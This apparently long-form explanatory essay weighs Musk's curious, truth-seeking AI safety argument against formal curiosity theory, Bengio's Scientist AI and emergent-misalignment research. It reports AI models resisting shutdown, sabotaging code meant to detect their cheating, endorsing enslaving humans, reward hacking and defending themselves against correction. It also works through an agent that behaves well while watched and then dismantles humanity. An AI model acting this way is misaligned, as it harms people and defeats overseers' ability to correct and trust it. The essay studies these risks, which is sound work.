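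In the July talks, one of xAI's engineers came closest to addressing the problem. He said that the company's mission of understanding the universe included understanding how advanced AI works internally, since aerospace engineers probably couldn't build a safe rocket without knowing how it worked. If researchers could read an AI's goals directly, they wouldn't have to infer them from its behaviour. This would improve safety, but it would help a company that wanted an obedient or kind AI as much as one that wanted a curious AI.

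### Orders first, or curiosity first

Alexander wanted developers to concentrate on AI that follows orders. He argued that Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious, and when it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop and it would. If Musk made it maximally curious from the start, he could never change his mind. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that no single simple objective captures what people want from AI, so designers will make mistakes, and the hard part is building an AI that lets them correct it.

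Musk accepted this reasoning for robots. On 14 July he said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, must have a hard-coded local cut-off that no update from the internet could change. He proposed no similar safeguard for the curious superintelligence, although it would be more dangerous.

Alexander's objection about training also applies to obedience, since an AI rewarded for following orders may have learned to please whoever is watching, and might ignore "Stop!" when it mattered. He knew that the field had not yet solved this. An obedient superintelligence would also give enormous power to whoever it obeyed, and Alexander credited Musk with not wanting to be a dictator. Alexander hoped that many people would have their own AIs and give them different orders, leaving a world with many competing goals, much like the present one. This resembles Musk's hope for merger, and it fails in the same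 way if one AI gets far ahead of the others.

In the long run, Alexander wanted to go beyond obedience to an AI that reasoned about morality. Perhaps it would be instructed to do what Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and Peter Singer would jointly favour if they were superintelligent, unbiased and fully informed. He thought starting there would be a mistake because developers would get it wrong.

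A few early readers on LessWrong were more sympathetic to Musk. One reader complained that "curiosity" in machine-learning research mostly meant seeking novelty, so a powerful curious AI would rearrange the universe as fast as it could. A defender of xAI replied that its founders were too good to adopt such a crude definition. The defender argued that anyone who rearranged things that fast would soon be bored, and that a better account of curiosity would leave time to enjoy what one had found. The defender also compared Musk's idea to the work of Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists known for open-ended search, in which a program looks for new and different results instead of working toward a fixed target.

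The defender didn't think curiosity would be enough, however. An open-ended AI would probably modify itself to see what that was like, and people could not hope to control it or impose their chosen goals on it. It would therefore need to take proper account of the interests of sentient beings, if only to avoid torturing them out of curiosity, and researchers would have to invent new methods to make it do so. This addition makes the plan much safer, but the AI would then spare people because it cared about them, whether or not it found them interesting.

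## What formal theories of curious machines say about that claim

Computer scientists defined curiosity mathematically long before Musk proposed a maximally curious AI. Their definitions allow a firmer test of the interest argument, the claim that such an AI would keep humans because they are interesting. Each definition specifies a quantity that a curious agent tries to maximise, so one can ask when keeping people would yield more of it than getting rid of them.

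The most developed theory starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and revises its beliefs about which world it is in. It considers every world a computer program could generate, initially giving more weight to simpler ones. It then picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. No real computer could carry out these calculations. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that AIXI and its variants are models of rational behaviour, not practical ways to build a learning machine.

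Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the reward from AIXI. The new agent needs no teacher to reward it, because its goal is to explore its entire world optimally. Aslanides and colleagues point out that a program for such an agent differs from one for an AIXI-style agent only in what it maximises. It has the same intelligence but a different goal, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

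### Information gain as the reward

Orseau's first agent earned more reward the less likely it had considered the things it then observed. This works in deterministic worlds, where chance plays no part, but goes wrong elsewhere. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore defined an agent whose reward is information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for an observation *e* is

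IG(*e*) = H(*w*) − H(*w* | *e*), where H(*w*) = −Σ *w*(ν) log₂ *w*(ν).

ν (nu) stands for one hypothesis about how the world works, and *w*(ν) is the probability that the agent gives it. Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. H(*w*), called entropy, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is before the observation, and H(*w* | *e*) measures how uncertain it is afterwards.

Suppose a robot on Mars knows that exactly one of eight caves contains ice and considers all eight equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs is 3 bits. A radar scan that identifies the right cave reduces the entropy to zero, so the robot's reward is 3 bits. A cruder scan that reveals only whether the ice is in one of the four northern caves gives a reward of 1 bit. Once the robot knows which cave contains the ice, repeating either scan gives no reward, however remarkable the cave is.

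Over the agent's life, the gains add up to its initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty, so the total can never exceed its initial uncertainty. Aslanides and colleagues ran their experiments on small grids of tiles, and they note that a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile already has about 70 billion possible layouts. An agent that considered all of them equally likely could earn 36 bits by exploring the grid and nothing after that. There is much more to learn about human civilisation, but if the agent's uncertainty about people is finite, the reward it can get from learning about them is finite too. An agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds may always have something left to learn, though not necessarily about humans.

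Orseau proved that his 2011 agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" for certain ways of weighting the near and distant future. Roughly, as time passes, its choices become as good as those of an ideal agent that already knew how its world would respond. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the guarantee holds for both kinds of reward in deterministic computable worlds. AIXI has no such guarantee because it may stop exploring too soon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a knowledge-seeker can concentrate on exploring because it never has to choose between exploring and collecting reward.

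Orseau and colleagues showed that, in worlds that include chance, the 2013 agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps from which it could never escape. Both abilities would make it an excellent scientist, but neither protects the things it studies.

### Surprise, noise and the television

The difference between surprise and information gain matters a great deal for the interest argument. If a screen shows one of eight patterns at random every second, an agent rewarded for surprise receives −log₂ ξ(*e*) bits for each observation, where ξ is the probability it gave that observation in advance. That comes to 3 bits per second, or 259,200 bits a day, indefinitely. An agent that seeks information gain and already knows the screen is random receives nothing, because it learns nothing new about the world from the patterns. With the caves on Mars,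 both agents receive 3 bits from the full scan, since the only source of surprise there is the robot's own ignorance.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau admitted that his 2011 agent had this flaw and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He said the 2013 agent would probably not fixate on one source of information for too long, and might explore elsewhere for a while before coming back.

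Being unpredictable therefore doesn't make people safe. If the AI seeks surprise, it will get more from a simple noise generator than from a civilisation. If it seeks information gain, new inventions and music will be useful to it only as far as they teach it something it didn't know about the world.

Neural networks can't keep a list of all possible worlds, so engineers usually reward them for something easier to measure. In one common method, a model predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. As the model learns one room, its errors there shrink, and the agent earns more reward by moving on to the next. Deepak Pathak and colleagues used this method to train agents to play Super Mario Bros. and a version of the shooting game Doom in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their model predicted only the features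 of a scene that help identify which action the agent took, so that things like wind-blown leaves wouldn't distract the agent.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them games. The agents often played well without ever receiving the game's score as a reward. But the researchers also put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent could then keep producing prediction errors without moving, and it learned to get through the maze far more slowly. Pathak's filter does not prevent this, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

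The researchers wanted an agent that explored, but their formula also rewarded an agent for watching television. This noisy-television failure is a small, real version of a case that Alexander called exaggerated, in which an AI replaces humans with random noise. Later methods handle noise better, and information gain avoids the problem in theory.

Developers of language models have used curiosity mainly as a training aid. Reinforcement learning can make a model settle too early on a few ways of answering. To counter this, Runpeng Dai and colleagues, in *CDE* (2025), added a bonus for answers to which the model itself assigned a low probability and for cases where several estimates of an answer's value disagreed. They reported a gain of about three points on a mathematics competition benchmark. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), by Yanming Wan and colleagues,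 came closer to making a machine curious about people by rewarding a chatbot for improving its understanding of the user during a conversation. The aim was to make its answers more personal, though, and the reward gives the chatbot no reason to keep a user around once it knows them well.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a curiosity drive would last in a superintelligence. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI can calculate how useful a piece of information would be for its other goals. It might replace its curiosity with this calculation to avoid wasting time on useless puzzles. This is plausible for an AI that is curious as a means to other goals, but an agent whose only goal was knowledge would have no reason to make the change. By their own reasoning, an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse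 to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. Musk's plan therefore requires curiosity as a final goal, and the bonuses used with language models don't aim to produce one.

### Why understanding something would make it boring

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. Unlike AIXI, the learner in his theory has limited computing power and can't consider every possible world. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the learner stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of the data. Its reward is the number of bits each improvement saves. If it finds a pattern that shrinks a recording from a million bits to 400,000, its reward is 600,000. Newton's law of gravity was this kind of progress, because one short formula replaced long lists of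 observations of falling objects.

This reward handles noise differently. The learner gets bored with random noise because it can't be compressed, and with a dark room because there is nothing left to compress. Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate at which data become simpler for a particular observer. A pattern is therefore interesting only while the observer is still learning it, as Schmidhuber (2010) says in a later version of the theory.

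On this definition, rarity alone doesn't keep something interesting, but rarity was Musk's main reason for thinking that a curious AI would value people. To stay interesting, people would have to keep supplying patterns that the AI didn't know yet but could learn. Since the AI stores its whole history and is rewarded for compressing that history, it could also keep finding such patterns in recordings of people after the people were gone.

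On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber predicted that curious AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, but "once they understand it, they lose interest". They would then find other AIs more interesting. He considers this good news for people, who would enjoy "some sort of protection" because the AIs weren't interested in them. Musk also expects people to be safe, but because AIs will be interested in them.

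Schmidhuber's version depends on the AIs finding what they need away from Earth. He wrote in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) that most AIs will be drawn to space because the Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He made the same forecast in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But he also predicted in the 2017 essay that the AIs' self-replicating factories will transform the entire solar system. Factories that caught most of the Sun's light could leave the Earth dark even if no AI had any interest in harming people.

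In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object to Schmidhuber's theory itself. An AI that wanted only to find simple explanations for its observations could build machines that turn a short "seed" into a long stream of random-looking data and then reveal the seed. With a 100-bit seed and a million bits of output, each machine would let the AI shorten its description of the data by almost a million bits. The AI could build as many machines as it liked, and none would require humans, science or art. Yudkowsky says he raised this objection with Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

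The objection is strong against compression progress but weaker against information gain. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can't create new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. The machines could use random seeds that the agent didn't know, but the 2013 agent gets no reward from random outcomes. Information gain is therefore the better definition of curiosity for a defender of Musk's plan.

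### Whether a curious agent would deceive itself

Knowledge-seeking has another real advantage over most goals. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what would happen if an AI could control its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that would replace what the agent observes with anything it likes, and compared four kinds of agent:

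- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward for ever. If it otherwise expected half the maximum, it would do so by the time it was more than two-thirds sure that the box existed.
- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes feeds itself the observations that count as success.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself a stream of data that is easy to predict, which blinds it to the world.
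- An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from observations it made up.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This supports Musk's choice of goal, since a powerful AI that preferred a comfortable delusion would be a poor scientist and probably dangerous. But they call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and they claim only that the agent would behave as designed, not that it would be safe for people.

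A "maximally curious" AI is like the knowledge-seeking agent, but Musk also describes truth-seeking as reducing error, which is closer to the agent that seeks correct predictions. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent designed only to predict its future might jump into a trap where every observation was the same. A knowledge-seeking agent would assign no value to jumping in.

Ring and Orseau next let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent now behaves as if its only aim were to survive, and the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents come to resemble it. The knowledge-seeking agent still seeks knowledge of the world, but it too must prevent changes to its code to keep choosing its actions intelligently. This is instrumental convergence in a formal model. Anyone who tried to correct the AI or switch it off would be part of the environment it was defending itself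 against.

Other goals may also avoid self-deception. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that cared about human health in this way would gain nothing by showing itself pictures of healthy people while real people were ill, because its model would still represent the real people as ill. The proposal requires an accurate model, and nobody knows how to define human health within one. But if it works, the delusion box is not a reason to prefer curiosity to concern for people.

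### A worked example: keeping humans or taking them apart

Suppose an agent that maximises information gain is deciding what to do with humanity. In this invented example, watching humans yields 10 bits a year, while dismantling them yields 80 bits at once and frees land and energy that the agent can use to learn 5 bits a year about other things.

The answer depends on how much the agent values the future. A discount factor of 0.9 means a bit next year is worth 0.9 of a bit now, a bit the year after is worth 0.81, and so on. Ten bits a year forever are worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 bits today, and dismantling is worth 80 + 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 130.

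| Case | Value of watching | Value of dismantling | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 100 bits | 130 bits | Dismantle |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 1,000 bits | 580 bits | Watch |
| Discount factor 0.99, and watching yields half as much each year | About 20 bits | 580 bits | Dismantle |

If watching humans always yields the same amount, the two choices are equally good at a discount factor of 0.9375, and a more patient agent keeps humans. Patience favors humans here only because they yield 10 bits a year and the freed resources yield 5. If the agent could learn 11 bits a year by using the same land and energy for something else, it would dismantle humanity however patient it was. So even if a superintelligence exploring the universe would be patient, as a defender of Musk could argue, its patience alone would not ensure that it kept humans.

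Accepting the defence that atoms aren't scarce also changes the result. If the agent already has all the matter and energy it can use, the freed resources are worth nothing to it, and watching people yields more information than dismantling them even at a discount factor of 0.9 (100 bits against 80). This is the best case for Musk's argument, but it fails if people become easier to predict. If the yield from watching halves every year, it totals less than 20 bits, and dismantling still yields 80.

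The table leaves out the agent's option to switch later from watching to dismantling. In the last row, its best plan is to watch for one year and then dismantle. Watching earns 10 bits in the first year, more than the 5.8 bits the agent loses by delaying the 580 it gets from dismantling. In the second year, watching would earn only 5 bits, which is less than it would lose by delaying again. Anyone who observed this AI during its first year would see it leave humanity unharmed, as Musk predicts, but could not tell from that behaviour what it planned to do next.

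The real quantities could be much larger or smaller than these. Dismantling people might yield little information that a harmless scan wouldn't, and killing the only known civilisation would destroy an irreplaceable source of information. A careful knowledge-seeking agent would account for that loss, but it would measure the loss in bits, and nobody knows how to estimate how many bits a superintelligence would expect from humans in a thousand years' time.

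Even if a curious machine keeps people alive to observe them, they may not live well, because information gain, compression progress and prediction error include no term for human welfare. If studying a peaceful city yields 10 bits of information a year and cutting off its water yields 12, an agent that maximises information gain will cut off the water.

Researchers have also used the mathematics of curiosity without making curiosity an agent's whole purpose. *BayesExp*, an algorithm that Aslanides and colleagues describe, pursues an ordinary reward and explores only when it expects to learn enough. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* draws on the 2013 agent for a design meant to prevent an AI from seeking power over the world. Yoshua Bengio's non-agentic design goes further and separates understanding the world from acting on it, so the AI could learn about humans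 without having to decide what to do with them.

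## How research on truthful and honest AI compares with "truth-seeking"

Bengio's design is the closest in technical research to Musk's truth-seeking AI. Musk wants a powerful AI that pursues truth as its own aim, whereas Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, wants an AI that estimates what is true without pursuing any goal. Other researchers have worked on narrower problems, such as getting AI systems to make fewer false statements or detecting what the systems internally represent as true. None of these programmes relies on an AI's pursuit of truth to keep people alive.

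### Accurate beliefs, honest reports and good aims

Musk uses "truth-seeking" to cover three properties that an AI could have separately: accurate beliefs about the world, honest reports of those beliefs, and aims that are good for people. In his case for a curious AI, he infers good aims from accurate beliefs. His complaints about rival chatbots are mostly about honest reports.

Suppose an AI runs a hydroelectric dam with the goal of earning as much as possible from electricity. It correctly predicts that opening the gates would be very profitable and would flood a village downstream. It tells the villagers that they are safe and opens the gates. The AI had accurate beliefs, but it lied about them and its goal was bad.

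Engineers could fix either fault without fixing the other. An honest version with the same goal would still cause the flood, but would announce it first. A version designed to protect the villagers but not to be honest might invent a gas leak to get them out of their houses faster. Better forecasts would fix neither fault, and they would help the profit-seeking version choose the most profitable time for the flood.

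Honesty still makes AI much safer, because people can act on an honest report. For example, villagers can leave after an honest flood forecast, and an engineer can close the floodgates by hand. But this only helps while people can intervene. Musk's curious AI has to protect people even after they no longer can, so it also needs good aims.

### Standards for what AI says

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. They defined honesty, lies and truthfulness separately and suggested ways to judge whether a statement was a "negligent falsehood", roughly one the system should have recognised as probably false. An outsider can apply this standard without knowing what goes on inside the model. The paper also considered who would enforce the standard, and warned that political interests could capture the judges and use them for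 censorship or propaganda. Musk has the same worry about programmed morality.

Since then, researchers have made more progress on measuring truthfulness than on enforcing it. TruthfulQA, a test published by Evans and others the same year, asked 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse because they had learned human errors more thoroughly. Researchers later tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. MASK, a test used in xAI's own safety policy, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure.

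### Finding out what a model believes

Also in 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report information it holds even when people can't check it. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but people watching the screen still see a diamond.

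A developer could train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI knows, and reward it when people judge its answers correct. But a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into plain language would earn the same reward as one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest report matters most. Christiano and his co-authors found counterexamples to the solutions they considered, and nobody has announced a complete solution since.

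Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They gave the model each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no". They then looked for a direction in the activations that assigned each version a probability of being true and kept the following penalty low:

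[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min[*p*(yes), *p*(no)]²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the minimum penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers.

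However, any feature that differs cleanly between the two versions of a question will satisfy the formula, whether or not it is related to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved this and gave examples in which the method found a different feature, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

The approach has done better where researchers already know some of the answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to these mistakes, measured by how well they told true statements from false ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that a method without human labels could match or exceed human supervision on a range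 of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant.

These results show that a model can say something different from what it represents as true, and that researchers can sometimes detect this. The results come from questions whose answers people can look up. A superintelligence that knew things nobody could check would raise the vault problem again.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio wants to build honesty into AI from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan in February 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to pursue it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The fullest account is a formal safety argument from July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

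He thinks both main stages of training give today's models goals nobody chose. Pretraining teaches them to imitate people, including people's drive to survive, and reinforcement learning teaches them to please whoever does the grading. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, prepared differently. A program would label almost everything people have written as a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain claim on a certain date. It would reserve plain factual wording for direct measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

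The system then learns to explain these records. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. When the system explains why somebody made a claim, it must also estimate how likely the claim is to be true. This gives it practice at judging facts in subjects such as history and psychology, where the training data contain many claims and few measurements.

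The predictor, the part that gives the answers, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior beliefs with all the data. A theory gets more weight the more likely it makes the data and the shorter its description is. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the data are considered.

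For example, suppose the system gives a new drug a 0.5 chance of working, then reads ten articles that say it works. If the drug works, the chance of seeing ten such articles is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.6, because the manufacturer pays for favourable coverage. The articles therefore raise the probability that the drug works only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If the data also include a trial result that is four times as likely if the drug is useless, the probability drops to about 0.27, whereas a model trained to continue the articles would still praise the drug.

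For harder questions, a component called the explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to work out its answer. People can read the steps afterwards.

Ordinary code, separate from the predictor, controls whether an answer is released. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. The same check could work as a guardrail for another company's AI agent, blocking actions whose predicted risk is too high.

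### Why its designers expect it to be safe

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only calculate probabilities. It would also start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

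Training can produce a goal even if the designers left it out. The July 2026 paper therefore requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the predictor is never rewarded for what its answers cause. Suppose a company published election forecasts from several versions of a model and kept the most accurate version. It might end up with one whose confident forecasts persuaded the losing side's voters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by training on a fixed set of data and choosing between versions only by how well they fit that data. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for changing those effects.

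Their main theorem concerns the chance that training nonetheless produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of the specified harm too far even behind the guardrail. In simplified notation:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones that fit the training target equally well, measured at the level of fit where that share is highest. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

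Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail fails to stop a mental-health chatbot from gradually harming 100 healthy users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

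The assumption matters because errors often have a common cause. A predictor that systematically underestimated slow harms would make most of those 10,000 mistakes at once, without any plot. The example shows why an elaborate scheme is unlikely to arise by chance, but it's a poor guide to the size of *R*.

### What could go wrong with it

The theorem's usefulness depends on how accurately *C* is estimated, and nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Randomly generated networks that can write a decent sonnet are also vanishingly rare, yet developers now produce such networks routinely because training rewards that ability. The safety argument therefore depends on the claim that Scientist AI's training never favours dangerous predictors, even indirectly. This is plausible for training that ignores consequences. But a system that must predict how people and other AIs plan will have to represent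 planning, and researchers don't yet know how often such a system would start to plan for itself. Bengio and colleagues propose searching trained predictors for dangerous ones, and they accept that such a search could refute their claim but not prove it.

They also say that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The explainer has to put its reasons into words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion, but beliefs that never reach the explainer could still influence an answer. The labelling step, on which everything else depends, is so far a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

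Another objection is that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone plays the move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. A predictor used this way would still be safer than an agent trained to get results, because it doesn't choose its answers for their effects. But the safety of the whole system would depend on whoever built the loop, and the July 2026 argument doesn't cover such larger systems or deliberate misuse.

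Customers mostly want agents, and Bengio has started to design one. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the honest predictor could estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and that an agent could use those estimates to choose actions. He believes a similar mathematical argument can cover this version. If so, the design would become more useful but somewhat less simple, because the system would now have goals, though only ones we can see.

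Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor used as a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent could fool it. An AI that learns from a fixed archive may fall behind one that runs its own experiments, since experiments are often the quickest way to tell causes from coincidences. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim applies to the predictor at a given level of computing power, so it doesn't show that LawZero could keep up with companies that spend far more.

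By mid-2026 the project was still mainly theoretical. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million and that building a model on the scale of the leading companies' models would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Retraining would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

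LawZero has also published experiments on ordinary models. Its researchers disturbed the activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a text, and they report that the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. Some of these disturbances resemble a technique used in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently then. That strengthens Bengio's case against relying on good behaviour in tests, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether his alternative works.

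### Scientist AI and Musk's curious agent

Scientist AI and a maximally curious AI would both try to understand the world, but only the curious one would act in order to learn. In the earlier example, an agent that maximised information gain cut off a city's water because it learned more that way. A Scientist AI trained as planned would have no reason to do this, because its data are fixed during training and training changes only its parameters. If asked, it would estimate what would happen to the city without water.

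The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues warns directly about Musk's description of truth-seeking as reducing error. An AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions, they write, might try to make the world more predictable. They want to prevent this by giving the AI no stake in whether its forecasts come true.

Scientist AI also depends more on people. It has no preference for human survival and would estimate the probability of extinction as it would that of any other event. Any protection comes from the people who set the harm threshold, obey the warnings and stop others from building something worse. Musk's plan is attractive because it is meant to work even if people can no longer do any of this. But Bengio's plan seems easier to test, because much of it concerns the accuracy of answers and the design of training, and doesn't require predicting what a superintelligence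 would find interesting.

### Whether an AI forced to lie would go insane

Musk also has an argument for truth that doesn't depend on curiosity. He told the investor Nikhil Kamath that forcing an AI to accept falsehoods could make it "go insane", according to Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe*. Aigazine reports that he connects this with a "woke virus" in other companies' models, and with HAL 9000 in *2001*. In *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Musk as calling such adherence "the only way to build safe AI".

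HAL is a poor example of insanity, at least as Musk tells the story. It was ordered to take the crew to the monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them, and killing them satisfies both orders. Its beliefs are accurate and its reasoning is sound, but nobody gave it the aim of keeping the crew alive. Even if HAL had been free to tell them everything, it might still have killed them if they had decided to turn back.

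Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere, provide better evidence for Musk's worry. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of answering requests for code with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

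Later work came closer to training a model to say false things. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

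Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was counting. One of them, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid shutdown. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then studied a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. When they asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

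These results give Musk considerable support. A company that trains a model to deceive people in one area may well damage its behaviour in others, and the damage can be hard to foresee. But the results don't support his explanation that the contradiction itself drives the AI mad. When Betley's team trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model showed almost no misalignment. The Anthropic team found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

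The best explanation so far is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such answers. An assistant that secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways, while one that writes the same code for a teacher is just being helpful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varied a lot from question to question, and that the model's activations before the harmful training partly predicted which questions would bring it out. This suggests that the training strengthens tendencies the model already has rather than causing a general breakdown of its reasoning. The models that made mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt are also evidence against a general breakdown, since researchers could still read most of the right answers from their activations.

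None of these experiments tested politically cautious answers, which are Musk's main complaint. Bad medical advice and hidden security holes hurt the person who asked, whereas a politically cautious answer is usually meant to avoid offence. Such answers may also have bad effects, but finding out would require training a model on them and measuring the result. If pressing a model to state political claims against the evidence did corrupt the rest of its behaviour, that finding would apply to claims that suit Musk's politics as much as to anyone else's.

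## 2024–2026: what Neuralink's implants can do and what merger would require

Musk's merger remedy starts from a device that people already use, whereas nobody has built the truth-seeking superintelligence he describes. On 28 January 2024 a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of bone from the skull of Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. A robot then sewed electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* describes the operation. About three weeks later, Musk announced that the patient could move a cursor "by just thinking" (Fortune, 2024).

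### From a neuron to a cursor

Neuralink's N1 implant is a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading or writing brain signals. It is about the size of a US quarter and fills the hole cut in the skull for it. Neuralink says it has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a human hair. A robot inserts the threads because they are too fine for a surgeon to place by hand. The company's 2019 design paper described a version, tested in rats, with 3,072 electrodes on 96 threads.

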